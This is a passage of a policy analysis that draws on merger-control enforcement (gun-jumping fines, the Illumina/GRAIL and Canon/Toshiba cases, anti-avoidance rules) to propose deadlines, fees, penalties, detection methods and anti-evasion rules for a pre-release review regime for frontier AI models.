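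### What should happen when the deadline passes

There are good reasons for the lapse rule in OpenAI's blueprint, which would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. An official who clears a model that later does harm can expect to be blamed, while hardly anyone except the developer will notice the losses from a slow decision. Without a lapse rule, a careful official would keep asking questions.

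A lapse rule also protects developers from political delay. If developers could not release a model until officials approved it, an administration that disliked a company could hold back its products by doing nothing, and the company would have no refusal to challenge. CAISI's informal reporting to the White House makes this a practical concern.

Khan objects that the rule weakens as the evaluator gets busier, whereas a product normally stays off the market until someone has checked its safety. Congress could also end the reviews in practice by cutting CAISI's budget, without repealing the law.

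This could happen quickly. Suppose the regulator has two teams, each team needs 25 days to test a model, and the law allows 30. The teams could test 29 models a year if filings arrived evenly, which is more than enough for the present number of frontier developers. But suppose five developers file on 1 September, hoping to launch in the autumn. The teams finish two models on 26 September and start on two more. On 1 October the other three developers may release their models, although two are only five days into testing and the third has not been tested.

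A developer whose model might not pass review could choose to file in a busy week. The regulator could test the most dangerous models first, but it would have to rely on the developers' own results to guess which those were.

OpenAI partly anticipates the problem in its blueprint. It would make evaluations compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and it asks Congress to fund both. But CAISI could have enough capacity in the first year and too little in the third, when there might be twice as many filings.

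For hosted models, an AI regulator could follow the American approach and keep its power to act after the deadline. If the deadline passed before the testers finished, Marlow could launch Tern 1.5 on its own servers while testing continued, and the regulator could order a withdrawal if the testers found a serious problem.

Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so it would make sense to exclude open-weight releases from automatic permission. A missed deadline would then allow a hosted launch but not publication of the weights. A developer whose model had waited too long could ask a court to order the regulator to decide. The exclusion would be hard on developers who release only open models, so they would have the strongest claim to be reviewed first.

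### More time or more money

Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. If the regulator in the example could take 30 more days, the deadline for the three remaining models would move to 31 October. The two teams would finish two of them on 21 October but could not finish the fifth until 15 November, so it would still be released untested. The extension would reduce the number of unexamined models from three to one.

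Extensions could easily become routine. A regulator that can always take 60 days has little reason to finish in 30, and the EU's experience with pausing merger review deadlines suggests that authorities use the time the law gives them. The law could limit the regulator to one extension per model and require it to state in writing which tests remained and why. It could also require a yearly count of extensions, so that Congress could see whether the office needed more staff.

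Filing fees address the shortage directly. The EU charges nothing for a merger notification, but the United States charges according to the size of the deal. Congress set the range in 2022 at $30,000 to $2.25 million, and the FTC adjusts the amounts each year for inflation. The FDA has charged drug companies for its reviews since 1992, and in return it accepts targets for how long they take.

In the example, the regulator would need five teams to test all five models within 30 days. If each team had ten experts at $350,000 a year, the three extra teams would cost $10.5 million a year, or $525,000 per filing if there were 20 filings a year. The extension would instead delay two developers by 20 days each and one by 30, a total of 70 days. At the $10 million a day assumed earlier for the cost of waiting, that comes to $700 million. The daily figure is invented, but it would have to be more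 than 60 times too high for the extension to be cheaper.

Developers could also afford a fee large enough to fund the whole office. If CAISI needed $100 million a year and developers filed 20 models for full review, the fee would have to average $5 million. A developer losing $10 million a day would recover that amount if the funding shortened its wait by half a day. The fee could rise with revenue or training cost, so that small developers would pay much less, as the parties to smaller mergers do.

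Fees have problems too. With only about five frontier companies paying, the regulator would lose a noticeable share of its income if one of them delayed its next model, and it might hesitate to offend a company that supplied a quarter of its income. An annual charge on every large developer would provide steadier income than a fee for each release, and would not reward the regulator for having more models to review. Congress would also have to let the regulator spend the money, since fees that went into the general budget would not fund its staff.

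Funding would take time to help. The regulator would have to find people who know how to test frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would be reviewing. Some hires would also need security clearances before starting. Khan notes that such hiring calls for rules on conflicts of interest, which OpenAI's blueprint does not mention. During the first year or two, the regulator would probably need the extension however high the fees were. The statute could allow 30 extra days at first and reduce them to ten once the new teams were working.

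## Setting penalties and detecting breaches

Even a well-funded regulator can review a model before release only if the developer submits it and waits. Merger authorities enforce the wait mainly with fines. The largest fine was €432 million, but the company never had to pay it.

### The fines so far

The table covers five European cases and two recent American ones. Chambers gives the original European amounts. For the American cases, the legal maximum is the highest daily penalty multiplied by the number of days in breach and by the number of companies.

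| Year | Company | Conduct | Fine | Legal maximum | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Electrabel | Took control of a French power company without notifying | €20 million | 10% of turnover | EU courts upheld it |
| 2014 | Marine Harvest | Bought 48.5% of Morpol before notifying | €20 million | 10% of turnover | EU courts upheld it |
| 2018 | Altice | Influenced PT Portugal before clearance | €124.5 million | 10% of turnover, roughly €1.2 billion | EU courts cut it to about €115 million |
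| 2019 | Canon | Bought a Toshiba business through an interim buyer | €28 million | 10% of turnover | General Court upheld it in 2022 |
| 2023 | Illumina | Closed its purchase of GRAIL during the review | €432 million | 10% of turnover, the amount imposed | Commission withdrew it in 2024 |
| 2025 | XCL, Verdun and EP Energy | Gave the buyers early control of EP | $5.7 million | About $14.6 million | None, because they settled |
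| 2026 | Edwards and Genesis | Closed a deal without filing | $12 million | About $77 million | None, because they settled |

Apart from Illumina's, these fines were small for companies of this size. The XCL penalty was about 0.4% of the $1.4 billion purchase price. During the negotiations, XCL's executives wrote that they had "moved materially on price" and could not give up immediate approval rights over EP's drilling, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. XCL Resources Holdings, LLC* (2025). Early control may well have been worth more to XCL than the penalty, although the complaint contains no estimate of its value.

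Worldwide fines for breaking merger procedure vary widely from year to year because of a few large cases. A&O Shearman's *Antitrust authorities on high alert for merger control violations* (2025), a law firm's survey of the main jurisdictions, puts them at $119.9 million in 2022, $528.4 million in 2023 and $29.1 million in 2024. Without the Illumina case, the 2023 total would have been about $61 million. *The toll of non-compliance*, also by A&O Shearman, reports $62.7 million in 39 decisions for 2025, but 83% of that was for breaking the conditions of an approval. Gun-jumping and misleading information together accounted for only about $11 million, more than half of it from the XCL case.

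### How the EU and the US calculate a fine

The EU Merger Regulation caps a fine at 10% of the company's worldwide turnover. Below the cap, the Commission considers how serious the breach was, any aggravating or mitigating facts, and what would deter others, according to Law360's *EU Illumina Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach*. The Commission has published a formula for cartel fines but not for merger fines. Altice's fine was about 1% of its revenue and Illumina's was 10%, so a company can't predict the amount with much confidence.

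American law currently caps the penalty at $53,088 per company for each day of violation. The government normally raises the cap every year for inflation. It cancelled the 2026 increase because a lapse in federal funding had left it without price data for October 2025, according to the White House budget office's memo *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* (2026).

The maximum penalty grows each day until the breach ends. That took 94 days in the XCL case, but Edwards and Genesis never filed, so their breach lasted almost two years. Edwards still paid about 25% of its maximum and Genesis 5%, according to National Law Review's *FTC Settlement Signals Continued Scrutiny of HSR Avoidance* (2026). Canon and Toshiba had paid about 75% of theirs in the American case over the Toshiba deal. Companies that settle usually get a discount. The FTC sought $77 million from the convenience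 store chain 7-Eleven for breaking a merger order and settled for $4.5 million.

European fines can therefore grow with the size of the company, while American ones grow with the length of the breach. A company with $50 billion in turnover could owe up to $5 billion under the European rule for a one-day breach. At the American daily rate, the breach would have to last about 258 years for the company to owe as much.

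China's experience suggests that a low fixed maximum does little to deter large companies. In July 2022 its competition authority fined Alibaba, Tencent and others the maximum, then 500,000 yuan (about $75,000), for failing to report more than two dozen deals, according to JD Supra. China raised the maximum tenfold that year.

### Illumina and GRAIL

Illumina makes machines that read DNA. In 2016 it spun off GRAIL, which develops a blood test to detect cancer early, and in September 2020 it agreed to buy GRAIL back. GRAIL had no turnover, so the deal met no filing threshold in the EU or any member state. But someone complained to the European Commission, which invited national authorities to refer the deal. France did so, and five other countries joined the request, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

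The Commission accepted the referrals on 19 April 2021, which triggered the duty to wait, as Davis Polk's *European Commission imposes highest ever gun-jumping fine* explains. It opened an in-depth investigation in July. Illumina closed the deal in August anyway and announced it publicly. In October the Commission ordered Illumina to keep GRAIL separate while the review continued, and in September 2022 it prohibited the merger.

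The Commission fined Illumina on 12 July 2023. It found that Illumina had "strategically weighed up" the risk of a gun-jumping fine against the break-up fee it would owe if the purchase failed, and had considered the profits it might make by closing early, even if it later had to sell GRAIL. *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger* (Proffitt, 2023) quotes both findings and Illumina's reply. Illumina said that nothing in the United States prevented it from closing, that the deal would have expired before the Commission decided, and that it had voluntarily kept the two businesses apart.

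The Commission treated that separation as a mitigating factor but still imposed the maximum fine. Its calculation had apparently come out above the 10% cap, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission's record gun-jumping fine on Illumina serves as warning*. The Commission also fined GRAIL €1,000, the first time it had fined the company being bought.

Illumina faced a $300 million break-up fee if it abandoned the deal. It set aside $453 million for the fine, according to Mondaq's *Did Illumina know the record gun jumping penalty was coming*, which also finds signs in the company's proxy statement that it weighed the fine against the fee. On those two figures alone, closing the deal was cheaper if Illumina saw less than a two-in-three chance of ultimately having to pay the fine. It was already contesting the Commission's jurisdiction in court, so a lower estimate would have been reasonable.

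On 3 September 2024 the Court of Justice agreed with Illumina on jurisdiction and annulled the decisions by which the Commission had accepted the referrals. The Commission then withdrew the fine, the prohibition and the order to unwind the deal because it had lacked jurisdiction to adopt them, according to its announcement, reprinted in EU Reporter's *Commission withdraws several decisions in the Illumina/GRAIL case*. Agence Europe's *Commission withdraws previous decisions on merger between Illumina and GRAIL* (2024) dates the withdrawal to 6 September. A&O Shearman also reports that the fine was withdrawn. Chambers says the court annulled it, but the court had ruled only on the referrals. Its judgment left the fine without a legal basis, and no court decided whether a 10% fine was proportionate.

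Illumina had spun off GRAIL again in June 2024, after losing a parallel case in the United States, and unwinding the purchase cost it billions of dollars, according to Girardet, Saha and colleagues (2024) in *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition*. GRAIL filed a case against the EU on 1 April 2026 and is seeking €33 million plus interest, as Crofts (2026) reported in *Grail seeks EU damages, costs over illegal veto on Illumina deal*.

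An AI developer that thought the law didn't cover its model might take the same risk. A higher fine would do little to deter a developer that expected a court to cancel it. Clear thresholds would probably help more.

No other company has deliberately closed a deal while the Commission was reviewing it, but the threat of fines may not be the main reason. Under Article 7(4) of the Merger Regulation, the validity of a deal closed too early depends on the Commission's later decision, and few banks or shareholders want to fund a purchase that might be void. An early AI release has no such weakness, because the model works just as well for its users whether or not its developer waited.

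### What it would take to deter an AI developer

A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. It would take in enough to cover the American merger penalty of $53,088 a day in about 33 seconds. The fine of $1 million a day in S. 5616 would be about 0.7% of its daily revenue, while a fine of 10% of its annual revenue would be $5 billion. For Marlow, the invented developer with $3 billion in annual revenue, $1 million would be about 12% of daily revenue.

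Comparing fines with revenue is misleading, though, because most of the money would have come in anyway. Customers would have kept paying for the older model during the wait. What matters is the extra profit from releasing early, roughly

E = R × s × m × d,

where R is daily revenue, s is the share by which the new model raises it, m is the share of the extra revenue left after the cost of running the model, and d is the number of days gained. A developer that cares only about money will wait if the expected fine is larger than E. If k is the chance that the regulator catches the breach and collects the fine, the fine has to exceed E/k.

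Nobody has published good figures for s or m, so the table uses a wide range. It assumes that the developer with $50 billion in revenue launches 30 days early and keeps half of the extra revenue as profit.

| Extra revenue from the new model | Extra profit per day | Extra profit over 30 days | Fine needed if the regulator catches one breach in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1.4 million | $41 million | $411 million |
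| 10% | $6.8 million | $205 million | $2.1 billion |
| 30% | $20.5 million | $616 million | $6.2 billion |

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $30 million over the 30 days, which is too low to deter the developer even in the first row. A fine of $10 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's maximum for defying an emergency order, comes to $300 million. That would deter the developer in the first two rows if it were sure to be caught, as would a fine of 1% of turnover, which is about what Altice paid. The full 10% of turnover would be enough in every row if detection were certain, but not in the last row if the regulator caught only one breach in ten.

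The gain could be larger or smaller than the table shows. If the early launch won customers from a competitor and they stayed for a year, bringing in 1% of annual revenue, the developer would make another $250 million. If the developer would have spent 20 of the 30 days testing anyway, it would gain only ten days, and the middle figure would drop to $68 million.

A daily fine works poorly for published weights. If the breach is the act of publishing, it might last one day and bring a fine of $1 million. If the breach lasts as long as copies remain available, the developer can never end it. The statute should expressly set a single fine for publishing weights early.

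A fine based on a percentage of turnover also has a gap, because a laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on research and sells no products would owe nothing. The EU's AI Act has a fixed alternative of €15 million for such cases, but that is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. A better cap would be 10% of yearly turnover or 10% of yearly AI spending, whichever is higher. For Marlow, which spends $4 billion, the cap would be $400 million.

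Fines this large should be reserved for developers that knew they had to wait, or would have known if they had checked. A late form or an honest mistake about a borderline update should draw a fine closer to the €5,000 that Essilor paid in Spain. A&O Shearman found that merger authorities reduced fines by up to 60% in some 2024 cases where companies reported themselves, made a missed filing or settled. Reductions for coming forward seem worth copying for AI, because they would give a developer that discovers an unapproved use of its model a reason to tell the regulator that day.

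### How merger authorities find out

Authorities have learned of breaches in different ways. Illumina announced its own, and the Commission read about Altice's in the press. The FTC was already investigating XCL's purchase for its effect on competition, and some of the evidence came from the companies' emails.

While investigating another Edwards deal, the FTC discovered that Edwards had bought the heart-valve company JC Medical without filing. A day after that purchase, Edwards had agreed to buy JC Medical's only competitor in clinical trials, and without this second deal the FTC might never have noticed the first. The FTC also found that Edwards had told the competitor there would be no filing because the price was "below the threshold! Intentional", according to Weil's *Mind the Threshold*.

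There seem to be no good statistics on how merger breaches are discovered, but there are some for antitrust cases in general. A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026) found that complaints started 32% of the 2025 cases and the authorities' own work 25%. Companies seeking leniency started 11% and whistleblowers 3%. The origin of the rest was unknown. An authority that relied only on insiders would therefore miss most of its cases.

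Merger enforcement is also slow. Illumina's fine came about 23 months after it closed the deal, and the XCL settlement more than three years after the companies amended their contract. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 153 days. If AI penalties took as long as merger penalties, a developer would have replaced a model several times before being fined for releasing it.

### Finding an early release

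If a developer released a model to the public before clearance, an AI regulator would usually learn of it the same day, because developers announce their models to attract customers. The regulator would only need to check whether the version was on its cleared list. A release under a false name, or to a few partners, would take longer to find, but competitors waiting for their own clearance would have a strong reason to report it.

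A developer that gets clearance for one version and then serves another is harder to catch. The regulator could check that the served weights have the same hash as the filed weights only if it had access to the developer's servers. Without that access, it could give a private set of problems to both the filed copy and the public service. It would need to compare overall scores, because a model's output is partly random and individual answers would differ even if the two models were identical. If the filed copy solved 40% of 400 problems and the public service solved 50%, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 comparisons. That would justify an inspection, though the gap could have an innocent explanation, such as better search tools around the same model.

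### Finding hidden internal use

Internal use leaves no public trace. Outsiders had little reason to ask about one OpenAI research model until the intrusion into Hugging Face drew attention to it. Ideally, a regulator would learn of such use before it harms another company.

Employees are the likeliest source. If *n* people know about a breach and each has an independent chance *w* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

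1 − (1 − w)^n.

If each person who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. These figures are illustrative and assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who share an office and own shares in the same company are not fully independent. Still, a developer would find it much harder to hide use by all its staff than use by a small research group. For the middle row of the earlier table, the fine needed to deter the breach would be about $240 million with 200 people and $1.1 billion with 20.

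Rewards for whistleblowers could raise the chance of detection. The US Justice Department now offers antitrust whistleblowers up to 30% of fines above $1 million, and paid its first award, of $1 million, in January 2026. At 30%, a $30 million fine would yield a $9 million reward, which may not tempt an engineer whose shares in the company are worth more. Small fines therefore weaken detection as well as deterrence. An AI law would also need to protect employees who report to the regulator, including from confidentiality agreements they have already signed.

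The regulator would need records too. The law could make developers log every use of a model above the danger level, including the model's version, the account and the model's permissions. If the developer sent the regulator a hash of each day's log, the regulator could detect later edits, but not sessions the developer had never logged. Inspectors might look for missing sessions by comparing the log with the company's total computing use, but 50 engineers using a model would need very little computing compared with a service with millions of customers, so their sessions could easily go unnoticed.

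Unannounced visits would catch more breaches if developers had to keep good logs. Suppose inspectors come on four random days a year and a breach lasts 30 days. If they can see only what is happening during a visit, they have about a 29% chance of arriving while the breach is under way. If the company has to keep its logs for a year, a later visit can also uncover it. The Justice Department has comparable powers over XCL and its partners for ten years. It can examine their records and interview their staff, and each company must appoint a compliance officer who reports any violations. Those companies agreed to this only after the government had accused them of a breach, whereas an AI regulator would need these powers over every large developer from the start.

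A company must not be able to reduce its fine by hiding a breach. In 2023 the British authority fined the car auction company Copart £2.5 million for breaching an order to keep a merger separate, but only £25,000 for failing to answer its questions, according to A&O Shearman's *Record EU gun-jumping penalty contributes to surge in merger control fines*. The maximum fine for withholding information was then £30,000, but since January 2025 it has been 1% of worldwide turnover. For AI, the penalty for a false log should be at least as high as the penalty for the use it conceals, because a developer facing a $5 billion fine would otherwise have an incentive to falsify the log.

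### Withdrawing a model and undoing its effects

A merger authority can also take away what the company gained. The Commission ordered Illumina to restore GRAIL to the independence it had before the purchase, within strict deadlines. Such orders are very rare, but the cost to Illumina suggests they can deter companies more than fines do.

For a hosted model, the equivalent is an order to switch it off. If the regulator acted two days after an early launch, the developer in the middle row would have gained about $14 million instead of $205 million, and a total fine of $30 million would be enough to deter it. Quick withdrawal could make up for a fairly low fine, but the order would have to come much faster than in the GRAIL case, where the Commission ordered the companies to stay apart about ten weeks after the closing.

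Withdrawing a model also harms customers, as it did when Fable 5 went offline, and it harms more of them the longer the regulator waits to order it. If the model has passed its first tests, the regulator could bar new customers and let existing ones keep using it until the review ends. The developer would then keep some of its gain, so the fine would have to be large enough to cover that amount.

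Ordering a developer to withdraw a model does not work once the weights are published, so deterrence then depends almost entirely on the fine. This is another reason to set the fine as a share of turnover or spending.

If Marlow's staff secretly and illegally use Tern 1.5 to build Tern 2, stopping that use leaves Marlow with the benefit. The regulator could also order Marlow to delete Tern 2, and there is a precedent for this. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. But deletion would be harsh if Tern 1.5 had only corrected a few programs, and it is hard to say how much help would justify it. The regulator could instead hold back Tern 2 until it had reviewed both models, which would remove the lead Marlow gained.

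### Restricting later releases

Edwards must give the FTC 30 days' notice before buying into any company that sells or is testing the same kind of heart valve, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC and DOJ Secure $12 Million Settlement for HSR Act Violations* (2026). The duty lasts five years and covers purchases too small to need an ordinary filing. An AI law could require a developer that released a model before its review was complete to notify the regulator of every new model for five years, including those below the compute threshold. The regulator would also need to watch for breaches of this duty. 7-Eleven, for example, incurred a $4.5 million penalty for buying a fuel station without giving the notice that an earlier settlement required.

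A longer wait would be a heavier penalty. If the developer in the middle row released two models a year and had to wait 60 days instead of 30 for each, the extra delay would cost it about $2 billion over five years, far more than most of the proposed daily fines. The regulator would also gain time to look closely at a company it had reason to distrust.

A six-month ban on new releases would cost the same developer about $1.2 billion. It would also reduce competition among the few frontier developers and keep a safer model from replacing an older one. Unless the ban covered internal use, the developer could go on developing better models and launch the best of them when the ban ended.

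### Penalties for individuals and partners

Merger law offers little evidence on punishing executives. Ryan Cohen, the chief executive of GameStop, paid nearly $1 million in 2024 for failing to file, but he had bought the shares himself as an investor. Brazil's authority fined the buyer and six individual sellers for closing a deal before approval. Individuals have gone to prison in other kinds of competition cases. The *Global antitrust enforcement report* describes an American healthcare staffing executive who was sentenced to 40 months in prison for fixing nurses' wages and concealing the criminal investigation while selling his company. In 2025, a Hong Kong court sentenced a cleaning company's employee to two months in prison for destroying and hiding documents during a raid.

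A personal penalty could still matter in AI, because a company with $50 billion in revenue may treat a fine as a business expense. The law could require a named senior executive to certify before each launch that the regulator has cleared that version, and to certify every few months that the logs of internal use are complete. Knowingly signing a false certificate would be an offence, and the company could not reimburse the executive's fine. Honest mistakes should carry no personal penalty, or the executive would have good reason to hide any they discover later. The signatory should have the authority to stop a launch, or companies will give the job to a junior compliance officer.

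The law could also penalise outsiders who take part in a breach. EP Energy paid half of the oil companies' penalty although it was the company being bought. A bank or cloud company that knowingly gave its customers access to an uncleared model could likewise pay a share. Most large businesses would then ask for proof of clearance before signing up, and the regulator could make this easy by publishing a list of cleared versions on the day of release.

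## Preparing for avoidance

A developer that wants to avoid the wait may be able to arrange a release so that the law seems not to apply, as merging companies have done with their deals for decades. Many of those companies' methods have an obvious AI equivalent, so legislators can prepare for them.

### Using an interim buyer

In early 2016 Toshiba was in financial trouble and needed to sell its medical equipment business before its accounting year ended on 31 March. Canon wanted to buy it, but competition authorities could not have cleared the deal by then. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment in Case T-609/19 Canon v Commission* (2022) describes how the sale went ahead in time. MS Holding, a company created for the purpose, bought voting shares in the business on 17 March for about €800. Canon paid the full price of about €5.28 billion in return for one non-voting share and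 options on the remaining voting shares. It used the options in December, after clearance.

Canon argued that it had not controlled the business until December and so had not carried out the merger early. The European Commission treated the two steps as one merger, and the General Court agreed. The court asked whether the companies would have made each transaction on its own, or only as part of a larger plan. Without the first step, Toshiba could not have given up the business and kept the money by the end of March. From the day of that step, Canon alone could decide who would finally own the business, even if the authorities refused to let Canon keep it. *EU General Court confirms EC decision fining Canon €28 million* (Jourdan, Czapracka and colleagues at White & Case, 2022) concludes that such structures now need the Commission's express permission.

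The FTC brought its own case over the same deal. Its staff pointed out that MS Holding had no reason to run the business well, because it would receive a fixed fee whatever happened. They were also concerned that Toshiba had already been paid and had left the business. If the review had found a problem, a court could not have restored the earlier position by stopping the sale.

Marlow, the invented developer, could try something similar by transferring Tern 1.5 to a new subsidiary, which would offer it to the public and pass the revenue back. If the duty to wait binds only "the developer", the two companies can argue that neither is covered, because the subsidiary did not develop the model and Marlow did not release it. The statute should therefore forbid anyone from offering a model that needs review until it is cleared, and treat companies under common control as one developer. If Marlow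 used a partner it does not own, the authority could ask, as the General Court did, whether the partner would have accepted these terms if Marlow had not needed a way around the review.

### Splitting one deal into several

In July 2024, Edwards Lifesciences wanted to buy JC Medical, a heart-valve company, from Genesis MedTech. Deals above $119.5 million required a merger filing, and the two companies divided the price. According to the FTC, Edwards worried that a review would delay the purchase while it was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor in US clinical trials.

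Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) reports that after Edwards had noted the filing problem internally, JC Medical's chief executive suggested that Edwards could make up the difference in price by investing in Genesis. Edwards then paid $115 million for JC Medical, plus possible milestone payments, and agreed to buy $25 million of non-voting shares in Genesis. The filing rules normally don't count non-voting shares toward the threshold, so on paper the deal stayed just below it.

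The FTC counted both payments as the price of JC Medical, for a total of $140 million. According to Arnold & Porter's summary of the complaint, the companies had negotiated the payments together and sent both term sheets in a single email. They signed and closed the deal on the same day without announcing it, and JenaValve did not know about it when it agreed to sell to Edwards. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) obtains record US$12 million penalty* explains that the deal surfaced during the FTC's in-depth review of the JenaValve purchase. The FTC then used the missing filing against Edwards in court, arguing that Edwards had in effect admitted that buying both companies carried antitrust risk.

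Edwards and Genesis settled in July 2026 for $12 million, the largest American penalty for failing to file. They admitted no wrongdoing, and Edwards told MedTech Dive that it had complied with the law.

The legal basis was a rule from 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 801.90* (2010), the agencies disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the filing duty, and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In the rule's example, the owner of 20 hardware stores sells them to one buyer under five contracts of $12 million each, completed on five successive days. Each contract is below the basic threshold of $50 million, but the agencies would treat them as one sale of $60 million.

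FTC staff have reduced the rule to whether the benefit that motivates a deal's structure comes from avoiding or delaying the filing. Toshiba legitimately wanted money quickly, but it got it quickly only because Canon filed late. If companies choose a structure to save tax, and it also happens to remove the need to file, the staff see no avoidance.

Cooley counts only two penalty cases under this rule since 2000, Canon's and Edwards's. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) describes older cases, in which investors had a bank buy shares for them so that their own holdings stayed below the threshold. One of those investors, Donald Trump, paid a $750,000 penalty in 1988.

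A developer could split a release even more easily than a company can split a sale. The simplest way is to call a new model an update, or to get to it through several small updates. This would mostly fail if the law compared each version with the last one the authority reviewed.

A less obvious method uses an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. Marlow could publish a version of Tern with weak hacking skills, which would pass review, and a week later publish an adapter that supplies the missing skills. The adapter takes little computing power to train, so it would fall below any compute threshold. But it does nothing by itself, and nobody would publish it without the base model, so the law should make Marlow file for the combination before it publishes the adapter.

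No legislator will think of every such trick, so an AI statute probably needs a general rule like the American one. The FTC staff's question would work fairly well for AI models too. Dividing a model in two so that one part can run on a phone has a benefit unrelated to the review, but if Marlow does it only to launch 30 days sooner, the authority should treat the parts as one model. A rule this broad gives developers less warning of what is illegal, which matters when the fine could be 10% of turnover. The authority could use the rule freely to require a filing, but should have to prove intent before imposing a large fine.

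### Staying just below the threshold

A company that actually pays less than the threshold breaks no rule, even if it chose the price to avoid a review. The FTC staff accept this because the deal's substance matches its form. HSF Kramer cites this to argue that the staff's single question is too simple, since a buyer who lowers its price also benefits from not filing.

By the same reasoning, if a law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, a developer that stops training at 9.5 × 10^25 has made a somewhat smaller model and has not evaded the law. Punishing it would defeat the purpose of a clear number. If the model turns out to be dangerous anyway, the authority needs the power to designate it before release, as the European Commission can under the AI Act.

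Hidden computing power, by contrast, resembles Edwards's second payment. Suppose Marlow uses 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model, and a sister company uses another 4 × 10^25 to improve it. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold. But the FRONTIER Act adds later training "by the developer", so Marlow could argue that the sister company's share does not count. Marlow might also use a large model that it never releases to write the training material for a smaller one, and leave the computing power this took out of the total.

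The statute should count all the computing used to make a model, including the computing used to produce its training data, whoever paid for it. This would cover some harmless models, because developers often train on the output of older models, but the authority could clear those quickly. It could also require a short report on any training run above half the threshold, with no duty to wait. These reports would help the authority find hidden computing.

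### Hiring, licensing and minority stakes

Large technology companies have found ways to get much of what a merger offers without buying the other company. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed to pay $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a smaller chip company. It also hired Groq's founder, president and core engineers. Lawyers call such a deal an acquihire.

Nvidia did not file for merger review. The FTC office that handles filings has long held that a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the owner free to license others, is not an asset under the filing rules. Hiring people doesn't require a filing either. In a letter to Nvidia, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that the company may have structured the deal to escape review. They argued that Groq's technology would be worth much less to other licensees without the engineers who had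 been improving it.

HSF Kramer thinks the anti-avoidance rule does not reach such deals. Nobody held Groq on Nvidia's behalf, there was no later step in which Nvidia would take it over, and Groq is still in business. This seems right. The rule makes the agencies look at what the parties really did, and here the licence and the hiring were real. If those acts ought to need a filing, somebody has to add them to the list of acts that do.

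In the United States, the FTC and DOJ are considering whether to extend the filing rules to acquihires and some licences. Their *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) reports an increase in unreported deals that leave a company legally intact "but not competitively viable". Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* warns that acquihires and such licences are hard to define, and that a careless definition could require filings for many ordinary business deals.

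Other authorities have examined similar deals between AI developers and their larger partners. The table shows the outcomes in the UK, Germany, the EU and Brazil, as collected in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026).

| Authority | Deal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Microsoft and OpenAI; Microsoft and Mistral; Amazon and Anthropic | Not a merger the authority could review |
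| UK | Microsoft and Inflection | A merger, but harmless enough to clear |
| Germany | Microsoft and OpenAI | Outside merger control |
| EU | Microsoft and Inflection | Referral procedure closed |
| Brazil | Nvidia and Run:ai; Microsoft and Mistral; Google and Character.AI | Outside merger control |
| Brazil | Microsoft and Inflection | Review ordered, although the deal was below the revenue thresholds |

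In the Inflection deal, Microsoft hired most of a small AI developer's staff and licensed its models. Brazil's competition authority used a discretionary power to order a full review because the deal was economically much the same as an ordinary purchase. Another jurisdiction did not review the deal at all.

The British competition authority found that Microsoft had a high degree of influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it, partly because OpenAI had begun to get money and computing power from others. Microsoft later disclosed a stake of about 27%. Vaithyanathan thinks merger law misses the power that builds up through such stakes and supply contracts, but concedes that a wider test would also catch ordinary investments. According to Freshfields' *AI Dealmaking in an Era of Industrial Policy* (2026), the US, Germany, Japan and several other countries already have wider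 tests, which can require companies to notify large stakes that give no control.

These deals matter for a duty to wait because most proposals exempt small developers. Marlow could pay for a laboratory's research, supply its computers and take a licence to its model while owning only 27% of the laboratory. A rule on common control would not treat the two as one company, and the laboratory alone might have too little revenue to have to file. The law could close this gap by adding a backer's revenue and spending to the laboratory's own whenever the backer supplies, say, a quarter of the laboratory's money or computing and gets special rights to the model. An investor without such rights would not count. Hiring a team should not by itself require a filing, since the engineers bring no model with them.

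### Launching first and filing later

In 2025 the drug company Novo Nordisk proposed to buy a smaller one, Metsera, by paying $6 billion upfront and filing for review afterwards. The FTC wrote to both companies that November, comparing the plan to Canon's and warning that companies could not evade review by splitting an acquisition into steps and "deferring the HSR filing to the end". Metsera sold itself to Pfizer, which had already obtained clearance.

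A developer could do the same by opening a "research preview" to a million people and filing only for the "general release" that follows. By the time the authority answered, the preview would have had most of the effects of a launch. If the law defines the forbidden act by who can use the model, calling the release a preview makes no difference. It would still help to state that a developer must file before giving access to any outsider other than approved testers, so that it cannot claim that it was free to choose when to file.

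### Releasing first in another country

There is no world merger authority, so each country applies its own thresholds and deadlines, and a deal that counts as a merger in one may not count in another. When the software company Synopsys bought Ansys for $35 billion, authorities in the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and South Korea all reviewed the deal. According to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, the four authorities outside the US concluded that the remedy, which included selling some products to a third company, also met their concerns. Companies facing several reviews generally wait for the slowest authority whose law forbids closing during review.

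Some merging companies have tried to complete their deal everywhere except in the country still reviewing it, which lawyers call a carve-out. Cisco and Technicolor did this in 2015 with a business that made television set-top boxes. Brazil's competition authority did not accept that the companies could keep the Brazilian part separate, and fined them 30 million reais.

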